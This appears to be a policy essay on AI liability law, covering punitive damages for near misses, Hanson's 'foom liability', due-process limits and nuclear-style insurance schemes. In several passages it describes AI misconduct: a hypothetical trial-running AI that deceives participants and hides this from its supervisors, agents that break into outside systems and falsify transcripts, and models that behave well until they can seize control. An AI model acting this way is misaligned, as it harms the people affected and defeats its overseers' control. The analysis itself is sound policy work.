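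Making investors or parents liable will not help if companies can pass their risks to someone poorer. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, in which Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that companies tended to sell low-value wells to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than similar wells that had not been sold. Some sales made economic sense, because small firms can keep a declining well running more cheaply, but sales also let richer companies avoid the cost of sealing.

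The ARCH Act's joint liability would block one version of this in AI but would do less about a thinly funded company that trained a dangerous model from scratch.

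## Punitive damages for near misses

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe can usually pay for a smaller accident. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that when such an accident suggests the model could easily have done far worse, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk to the compensation for the actual harm.

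Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 in compensation for the harm they suffered.

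### Calculating the award

Let N be the expected unpayable harm, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost, and let q be the chance of the payable accident. The developer pays the punitive award, D, only if the accident happens. For its expected payment to equal the risk it created,

q × D = N, so D = N / q

Suppose an incident does $50 million of damage. The conduct behind it had a 1% chance of causing such an incident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure that US regulators use, those deaths would cost $1 trillion, so N, their expected cost, is $100 million. Dividing N by the 1% chance of the incident gives an award of $10 billion, 200 times the actual damage.

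The award would greatly increase what the developer is willing to spend on safety. If it had to pay only compensation for the incident, its expected cost would be $500,000. A precaution that cost $20 million and halved both risks would save it $250,000, so the developer would not buy it. With the punitive award, the precaution would save the developer another $50 million.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a longer formula for one plaintiff's share of the award, S:

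S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. With one plaintiff and a fraction of 1, the formula gives the same $10 billion, because CP is $50 million and CT is 1% of CP.

Weil uses CT inconsistently. He defines it as expected harm but suggests measuring the harm that the system actually did. In his clinical trial example, he also divides exactly $2 billion among the participants, which is correct only if the trial was certain to go wrong. By that method, the developer in the other example would pay $100 million after the incident. Since the incident had only a 1% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $1 million for a $100 million risk. The award therefore has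 to rise as the incident becomes less likely.

### Awards that no company could pay

If the same conduct carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people instead of 100,000, the award would be $800 trillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would produce an award of $8 trillion. No developer could pay either sum, so developers would again be judgment-proof.

The scheme works for larger catastrophes only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that current insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. The example with 100,000 deaths has 100 near misses per catastrophe,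 so a developer able to pay $10 billion could just cover it.

American law also undervalues deaths. In almost every state, a dead person's family can sue for their own losses but not for the value of her life to her. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule means there would be no damages for a quick and painless human extinction, because no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. He doubts that courts would go that far, but wants legislatures to change the rule.

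### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed charging developers for near misses in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasoned that so specific a disaster should have many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans but fails. If developers had to pay more for closer misses, they would also work harder to prevent the disaster itself. His formula is

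D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is the total damages and H is the harm that victims suffered. Legislators would choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. Unlike in Weil's formula, N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
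- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

With M at $10 million, F at 2 and H at $50 million, an incident that met four conditions would cost the developer $960 million, and a fifth condition would double that amount.

Hanson was less worried about AI doom than some people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high but cost little if it was low. He later quoted the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI, as saying he could see the regime "actually helping" if it applied worldwide.

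Under this formula, courts would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that he finds the formula fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have a lot of discretion. But a developer could estimate what it might owe, which would be much harder under Weil's own formula.

### Punitive damages for undetected wrongs

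Economists usually recommend punitive damages for a different reason, which is to make up for the times a defendant escapes liability. If a factory pollutes secretly and gets caught one time in four, ordinary compensation makes it pay for only a quarter of the harm. Charging it four times the harm whenever it gets caught corrects this. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability.

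Weil applies the same reasoning to a developer that would escape most of its liability by going bankrupt. Multiplying the damages for the catastrophe would achieve nothing, since the developer could not pay even the original sum, so he would add the extra damages to the award for a smaller accident. Unlike the factory's extra damages, which represent harm that other people suffered, these represent harm that nobody suffered.

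### Which accidents should count

A chatbot that gets invoices wrong may cause a lot of payable harm, but fixing its arithmetic does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that precautions against the plaintiff's harm would also reduce catastrophic risk. He measures this with an elasticity, EP in his formula. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all payable harms.

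For example, an AI agent might sometimes break into outside computers and sometimes send wrong invoices, and both might cause the same expected harm. Halving the break-ins would halve the catastrophic risk, but halving the invoice errors would leave it unchanged. The average elasticity is then 0.5. Victims of break-ins would receive twice their proportional share of the punitive damages, and customers who were sent wrong invoices would receive none.

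Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warns that accidents with the right connection to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find. If the accidents a developer can pay for have no connection to that risk, the average elasticity is zero and the formula gives no result, so the developer would pay nothing for the risk.

### Suppressing the warning shots

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's formula guards against this in principle. In the main example, suppose the developer adds a filter that halves the chance of the $50 million incident but doesn't change the chance of 100,000 deaths. The correct award then doubles to $20 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million and gains almost nothing from the filter.

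But this works only if the developer has $20 billion and the jury realises how rare the filter made the incident. A developer with $10 billion would lose everything in an incident with or without the filter, so halving the chance of one would save it $50 million in expected damages. The formula therefore stops discouraging superficial fixes once the award exceeds what the developer can pay.

Concealing an accident would save the developer even more. If half of all near misses stayed secret, the award would have to double again to make up for the hidden ones, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend for undetected wrongs. Declining to test a model should not help a developer, because Weil would base N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known. In practice, though, a plaintiff would have less evidence of the risk without test results.

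The most dangerous models might not produce any near misses. Weil notes that a model with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it could do much more harm. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, worried that a very capable model would either cause no trouble or get away with it completely. Weil replied that some models would try to take control and fail, while others would pursue narrow goals without caring whether anyone caught them. He also argued that the scheme could work even if no near misses occurred, as long as developers thought they were likely. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release.

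### The requirement of malice or recklessness

Ramakrishnan quotes the Second Restatement, which reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as "reckless indifference to the rights of others". That usually means the defendant consciously disregarded a known, substantial risk. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove this against an AI developer, so he wants punitive damages to be available for ordinary negligence and under strict liability too.

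Other scholars have wanted to drop the requirement of egregious behaviour for reasons unrelated to AI. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages whenever a defendant might escape liability. But many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and it makes little sense to disapprove of a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

State courts could abandon the requirement, but Weil doesn't expect them to, because they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, who he says are much more prestigious than he is. A state legislature could change the rule for AI alone, although Weil concedes that tort reform laws almost always make suing harder.

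### Constitutional limits

Even if a state dropped the recklessness requirement, the Constitution's guarantee of due process would still limit the size of punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that his new BMW had been repainted before the sale. A jury put his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's supreme court allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the award and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct.

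The U.S. Supreme Court was more specific about the second consideration in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a suit against an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customer. The customer and his wife had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages, according to Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*. The Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process. It also suggested that punitive damages of four times the compensation might be close to the limit, and that an equal amount might be the most it would allow when the compensation is already substantial.

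The following table applies these ratios to the $50 million incident, which had a 1% chance of happening.

| Limit on punitive damages | Award | Developer's expected payment for a $100 million risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Nine times compensation | $450 million | $4.5 million |
| Four times compensation | $200 million | $2 million |
| Equal to compensation | $50 million | $500,000 |

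A plaintiff could argue that the court should compare the punitive award with the potential harm rather than the actual harm. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages although the actual loss was only $19,000. The plurality reasoned that the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. It also quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could still award thousands of dollars to discourage him from doing it again.

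That comes close to Weil's idea of a near miss, but *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes it much harder to use. A smoker's widow had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and may consider that harm only when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff.

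Weil's proposal depends on counting the risk to the 100,000 people who might have died in the example, even though they are not plaintiffs. A plaintiff who was also at risk could cite the danger to her own life, but if her life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is worth only $1,000.

Very large ratios sometimes survive. Oregon's supreme court upheld the widow's $79.5 million again, on other grounds, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's next appeal without deciding it. Weil also hopes that a statute would help, because the constitutional limits are partly meant to give defendants fair notice, which *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)* explains includes notice of how severe the penalty could be. A statute containing Weil's formula would give developers notice that they may have to pay for unrealised risks, but it would not remove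 the rule against punishing them for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could change that rule.

A legislature could avoid *Philip Morris* by making the charge a civil penalty that the state collects, though the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines would then apply. Weil's proposal to pay part of each award into an AI safety fund might raise the same problem. The Supreme Court has exempted punitive damages from that ban where the government neither brought the suit nor had a right to a share of the money.

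Weil was still promoting the idea in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him that included it. But the ARCH Act, which adopts his preferred strict liability, does not mention punitive damages. Tsalidis's bill would let a state attorney general seek civil penalties, capped at $5 million per violation unless the catastrophe involved critical infrastructure. The bill imposes liability only after a catastrophe has happened, so it does not cover near misses.

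### Who could estimate the risk

A jury applying Weil's formula would need to know how likely the catastrophe was. Suppose that, in the main example, the plaintiff's expert puts the chance of 100,000 deaths at 1 in 1,000 and the developer's expert puts it at one in a million. The award is $100 billion if the jury believes the plaintiff's expert and $100 million if it believes the developer's.

Weil would base the estimates partly on evaluations of the model. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying the two chances and the harm together, then adding up the results, would give a minimum for N, because the testers would probably miss some possibilities. He suggests organisations such as METR and Apollo Research could do this work.

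The jury would have to estimate the risk at the time the developer trained or released the model. Weil says in his article on the formula that the accident should not change the estimate, because nobody knew about it then. Elsewhere he says the way a model fails can reveal what its developer should have known. Both statements are reasonable, but jurors would find it hard to learn from an accident without exaggerating how predictable it was.

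Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect. This is true only if developers can pay every award. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $20 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $10 billion in assets would pay only $5 billion on average. Trout adds that unpredictable awards might lead companies to spend on lawyers instead of safety.

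His alternative is a regular survey of experts, which the government would use to set a fee for each training run. To encourage honest answers, the government would pay respondents more when their answers were more common than the group had predicted. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so most respondents would be independent, and a developer's own answers might not count towards its fee. A survey would produce more consistent figures than separate juries, but it could not correct a mistake that most experts shared.

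Weil replies that regulators also need to estimate the risk, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. But they often need much less precision than a jury does. A precaution that costs $100,000 and halves the chance of 100,000 deaths is worth taking whether that chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. A regulator could require it without choosing between the experts, whereas a jury would have to settle on a figure for the award.

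### The July 2026 incident

The Hugging Face break-in fits Weil's condition well, because isolating the test environment properly would have prevented the break-in and made a more serious loss of control less likely. But a court could award punitive damages only if Hugging Face's claim for compensation succeeded.

Suppose the plaintiff proved $5 million in losses, and that testing the agents as OpenAI did carried a 20% chance of an incident like this. The formula would give punitive damages of $5 billion if the tests also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $50 million if that chance was 1 in 100,000. The smaller award is ten times the compensation, just above the Supreme Court's usual limit, and it would be larger if the incident had been less likely.

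The evidence would not settle which figure is more accurate. The agents' coordination and falsified transcripts suggest they could have done much more damage, but their apparent interest in the scoring suggests they weren't trying to. Evaluators could repeat the tests in a sealed environment and count how often the agents tried something worse, but that would not show how often such attempts would succeed against a real hospital or power grid.

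Under current law, Hugging Face would struggle to win any punitive damages. In California, it would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and would have to connect a senior manager to the misconduct. Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. OpenAI's failure to pass on the May warnings may have been careless, but it would help OpenAI argue that no senior manager knowingly ignored the danger.

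Weil's scheme would remove that defence, but it would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to keep quiet, because identifying itself as the source of the attack might have cost it $5 billion. A legislature that adopted the scheme could reduce the damages against developers that report an incident promptly and increase them for those that hide one.

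## Liability caps, channelling and insurance on the nuclear model

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants because a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now requires reactor owners to buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents, and in return limits their liability. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that Congress wanted both to guarantee money for victims and to attract private investment. Several writers have proposed similar schemes for frontier AI.

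### A $30 billion reactor accident

The table applies the amounts in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) to a hypothetical reactor accident that does $30 billion of damage to people and property outside the plant.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Losses still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the damaged plant | $500 million | $29.5 billion |
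| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15 billion | $14.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million | $13.7 billion |
| Congress | Undecided | Undecided | Up to $13.7 billion |

Each reactor site must carry the most liability insurance it can buy, which is now $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this insurance in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

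A retrospective premium is a bill that reactor owners receive only after an accident. They split the losses above $500 million equally, wherever the accident happened. A $2 billion accident would cost them about $16 million per reactor, and a $30 billion accident would cost the full $158 million per reactor plus the surcharge.

Victims might have to wait for this money. The act limits the retrospective premiums to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting them all would take more than six years. If payments are going to exceed 15% of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for whom to pay first.

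The Price-Anderson Act caps reactor owners' liability for a nuclear accident at about $16.3 billion. If losses exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. If losses totaled $30 billion, Congress added nothing, and the court divided the money in proportion to losses, a family that had lost $1 million would get about $540,000.

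Private insurers would provide only 3% of the $16.3 billion, and reactor owners would provide the rest. The nuclear model is therefore mainly an agreement among companies to pay for each other's accidents.

For a severe release of radiation, which the act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", owners must also waive most of their legal defences. They cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that a victim was careless. Victims must still prove that the accident caused their losses.

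### Whom victims can sue

Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channelling, which makes the plant's operator the only company that victims can sue. As the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* explains, this applies whatever caused the accident. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the victims can sue only the operator.

The American version is called economic channelling. Victims can sue suppliers, such as a valve maker, as well as the operator, but the operator's cover pays for anyone who is liable. Brown (2021), writing on behalf of energy contractors, calls this "omnibus" cover. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) lists economic channelling among the main differences between the American and international systems.

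Either form of channelling leaves a supplier, such as a valve maker, with little to fear from a lawsuit. Congress wanted to protect small suppliers that could never have paid for a nuclear accident, but the Price-Anderson Act also protects General Electric and Westinghouse, and critics such as Ralph Nader have objected to this. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* adds that American suppliers wanted to sell reactors in Western Europe without facing claims for accidents there.

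For AI, the choice between legal and economic channelling would matter most when several companies had worked on a model. Suppose a fine-tuner removes a model's safeguards and a terrorist then uses the model in an attack. Under legal channelling, the victims could sue only the original developer. Under economic channelling, they could also sue the fine-tuner, but the developer's insurance would pay. The ARCH Act exempts most deployers from strict liability but lets victims sue them for negligence, so it uses neither form of channelling.

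### What the nuclear system has done

The largest test so far was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

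Payments after the Three Mile Island accident were well within the $140 million of private insurance then available. No American accident has ever required retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how smoothly owners would pay them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owners did not have to waive their defences. In 1996, a federal judge rejected the claims of about 2,000 residents who blamed the accident for their illnesses, because they could not prove that they had received enough radiation to cause them.

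In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned power plants argued that the liability cap, then $560 million, was unconstitutional. The trial judge agreed, partly because he thought the cap encouraged carelessness. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the waiver of defences and Congress's promise to act if damages exceeded the cap were a fair substitute for the right to sue for full damages. It also doubted that the cap would make utilities careless, because they still needed a licence from the NRC and an accident could ruin them by destroying the plant.

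Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurers have made nuclear plants safer. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their findings with its other customers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which utilities jointly own to insure their property, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

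This is good evidence that an industry body can discipline its members. But the utilities created the institute after Three Mile Island, when the NRC was tightening its own rules, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed to the later safety record.

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

The cap is a subsidy because without it reactor owners would have to bear or insure more of the risk. Its value depends on how likely the worst accidents are. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage. About $84 billion of that is above the cap, so the subsidy is worth $840,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million.

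Published estimates of the subsidy from the nuclear liability cap vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

According to a 2002 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credible estimates of the damage from a serious nuclear accident ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, while the industry's total liability was about $9.5 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

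### Trout's version for frontier AI

Trout would make developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against this liability, and victims could sue only the developers. This restriction, known as legal channelling, is closer to the international system than to the American act.

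Including near misses would bring in events like the Hugging Face break-in, but someone would have to decide which events "easily could have" become catastrophes. Trout suggests criteria such as the amount of damage, the type of technical failure and whether the incident involved critical infrastructure. The NRC's decision on Three Mile Island shows how much can depend on such a definition. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes.

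Compulsory insurance would ease the judgment-proof problem. In Trout's view, it would also help with the winner's curse, because a developer that underestimates the danger would still pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate. And if every developer had to buy cover, insurers would not be left with only the riskiest ones.

Insurers could also act as a kind of regulator. Competing insurers usually spend little on safety research, since their rivals would benefit too, and they hesitate to give customers unwelcome advice. Trout expects AI insurers to form a single pool, as nuclear insurers did, because none of them could cover the risk alone. The pool would keep the benefits of its research, and developers could not go elsewhere to avoid its inspectors. To stop the pool from overcharging, the government could regulate premiums or encourage developers to set up their own mutual insurer.

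Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would give victims more than they could otherwise collect. He also argues that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Weil would probably count doing less as a benefit, given his argument about activity levels.

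### Insurance that grows with the danger

Weil also wants compulsory insurance. In the framework summarised by the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the amount of cover a developer must buy would increase with its models' dangerous capabilities. A legislature might, for example, require $1 billion of cover for a model that gives novices little help with biological weapons and $20 billion for one that gives them a lot. If no insurer would sell the larger policy, the developer would have to make the model safer or keep it off the market.

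This would give considerable power over what gets released to insurers, who might refuse to cover a model simply because they did not understand it. It would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, unless someone else ran the tests. For losses too large to insure, Weil would rely on punitive damages for near misses rather than cap the developer's liability.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how nuclear companies document their safety practices. It cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. It also notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by outsiders if poor security made it possible, and argues that AI developers should be responsible for misuse in the same way.

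Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could encourage developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body certifying those that did. The Price-Anderson Act is weak evidence for this because its cap applies to every licensed reactor, and the owners have to meet the NRC's safety rules regardless of the cap.

### The government as insurer of last resort

Some catastrophes would cost more than private insurance could cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government promise in advance to pay for them and charge developers a fee based on the risk. He would estimate that risk with the survey of experts described earlier. He argues that the government will probably have to step in after a disaster anyway, so it should charge for this protection beforehand.

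He would return the fees to the industry as grants for research that reduces these risks, using a method called quadratic financing. The public money that a project receives depends on how many people or companies contribute to it as well as how much they give. Its total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one developer gives a project $1 million, the fees add nothing. If four developers give $250,000 each, the fees add $3 million, for a total of $4 million. The method therefore favours research that many developers find useful, but a few developers could exploit it by agreeing to support each other's projects.

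*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which insurers and the AI industry would pay first and the government would cover the excess. In return, the government could require better security and more transparency. The paper describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear system, although Congress has promised only to consider what to do.

Government protection can also make companies careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that "charity hazard", the tendency to buy less insurance when a rescue seems likely, could affect frontier AI if a disaster were large enough to require an emergency response and the industry too important to be allowed to fail. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and money, though the government may eventually have been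 repaid. A fee paid in advance would reduce this problem only if it rose and fell with each developer's risk.

### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear insurance policy covers a particular site, which an engineer can inspect. Copies of a frontier model may run in many data centres and, if the developer has published the weights, on computers that inspectors cannot find. Investigators can usually trace a radiation release to a reactor, but victims of an attack that used AI cannot claim on a developer's policy if they cannot tell which model was involved.

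Nuclear insurers have always had few accidents to learn from, so they study how disasters might happen instead of counting past ones. Trout thinks AI insurers could do the same. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail and work out which combinations of failures would cause a meltdown. This is harder for AI because nobody can yet break a frontier model into parts with known failure rates, and a new model may behave quite differently from the one the insurer studied.

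Misuse also makes AI harder to insure than nuclear reactors. Price-Anderson covers some theft and sabotage, but an AI model can have millions of customers, any of whom might try to use it as a weapon. An insurer would need to predict how determined those customers are as well as how well the model resists misuse.

Several developers could also incur losses at once if the same technique defeats the safeguards of all their models, and insurers may then have to pay out on many policies in the same month. The developers would be less able to help each other, because each would face its own lawsuits. Reactors can also share a design flaw, but an attacker cannot exploit it over the internet.

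A pool of frontier AI developers would have far fewer members. The operators of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. The utilities that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also served separate territories, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes with each other. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and would worry that an inspector who also visits their rivals could reveal confidential information.

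### What insurers will cover now

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a standard list of conditions that make a risk insurable. These include accidental losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, a risk the insurer can estimate, and a premium acceptable to both sides. A catastrophe caused by AI meets most of these conditions poorly. A liability cap would help mainly by limiting the largest possible loss and would not make the risk easier to estimate.

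Many older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default, but insurers are now adding exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. All American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides other cover for them, which no law does for AI.

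Some companies see an opportunity in these exclusions. Trout describes several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or offer special AI policies, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where he now works. Such policies could give insurers the experience with ordinary failures that they lack, but would be less useful for estimating the risk of an engineered epidemic.

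AI developers struggle to buy enough insurance. According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to get as much cover as it might need for potential lawsuits. EconoFact adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The catastrophes discussed here would cost far more than that settlement.

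Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The filing warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). Anthropic repeated the warning in an amended filing on 10 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, part of a suit by four non-profits to stop frontier AI development, cites the warning as evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

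Companies list unlikely disasters in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of what insurers could pay. The nuclear example still makes the warning plausible, because insurers offer only $500 million per site even after almost 70 years in which no American accident exceeded the private cover.

### Whether a cap would make developers less careful

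Trout's argument for a liability cap depends on setting the cap well above what developers can pay, and developers have become much richer since he made that argument. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A cap of $16.3 billion, the limit for a nuclear accident, would protect most of that money from victims' claims.

The table uses the three safety programmes from Ramakrishnan's example to show the effect on safety. It gives the programme that would be cheapest for a developer with $5 billion and for one with $131 billion, if the developer is strictly liable and the possible harm is again $200 billion.

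| Rule | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | Basic | Comprehensive |
| $16.3 billion cap, with insurance up to the cap | Advanced | Advanced |
| $16.3 billion of compulsory insurance, no cap | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| $16.3 billion cap, with five developers splitting everything above the first $500 million equally | Basic | Basic |

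The insurance makes the poorer developer more careful if its premium reflects how careful it is, but the cap makes the richer developer less careful. Copying the nuclear system closely would be worst, because a developer that caused a disaster would pay only about $3.2 billion, the same as each of its competitors. Developers would then have a strong reason to inspect one another, and the scheme would depend on how well they did so. Charging a larger share to the developer at fault would help.

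The Supreme Court's reasons for trusting utilities to be careful also apply less well to AI. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, but a developer whose model helped terrorists would still have its data centres and its model. Frontier developers also do not need a licence like those the NRC issues.

The case for a cap is that victims would get a definite sum without having to prove negligence. Insurance would still be available to pay them, whereas a developer that is rich today may not be rich when a court rules against it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which could use up much of its cash before a ruling.

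Mandatory insurance and the waiver of defences make compensation more certain, and a legislature can require both without capping liability. Insurers do not need a cap because their policies already limit what they pay. Japan requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but does not cap their liability. Even so, Fukushima's operator could not pay for the disaster without government help.

In 1957 Congress needed a liability cap to persuade companies to build reactors. Frontier developers are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without one, so legislators have less reason to offer it. They might still have to offer one if developers would not otherwise accept strict liability and compulsory insurance. In that case, the cap should be higher than what the richest developer could pay, which at present means a cap well over $100 billion.

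## Safe harbours that trade safety practices for protection from suits

A safe harbour protects a developer from some or all liability if the developer follows stated safety practices, such as passing an outside audit or publishing test results. Legislators in California, Illinois and Congress have proposed safe harbours for AI since 2025. The benefit to a developer depends largely on the legal effect of its compliance in court.

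### One blackout under four rules

Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to plan maintenance. In January an independent body certifies that the agent meets a published safety standard. In March the developer's engineers discover that the agent sometimes breaks into other companies' systems to get data, but managers postpone the repair. In July the agent breaks into a neighbouring utility's controls and causes a blackout during a heatwave. The blackout kills 120 people, and their families sue the developer for negligence.

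| What the certificate counts for | What happens to the suit |
|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the certificate against the March discovery and probably finds the developer careless |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the families produce evidence to the contrary, such as the March discovery |
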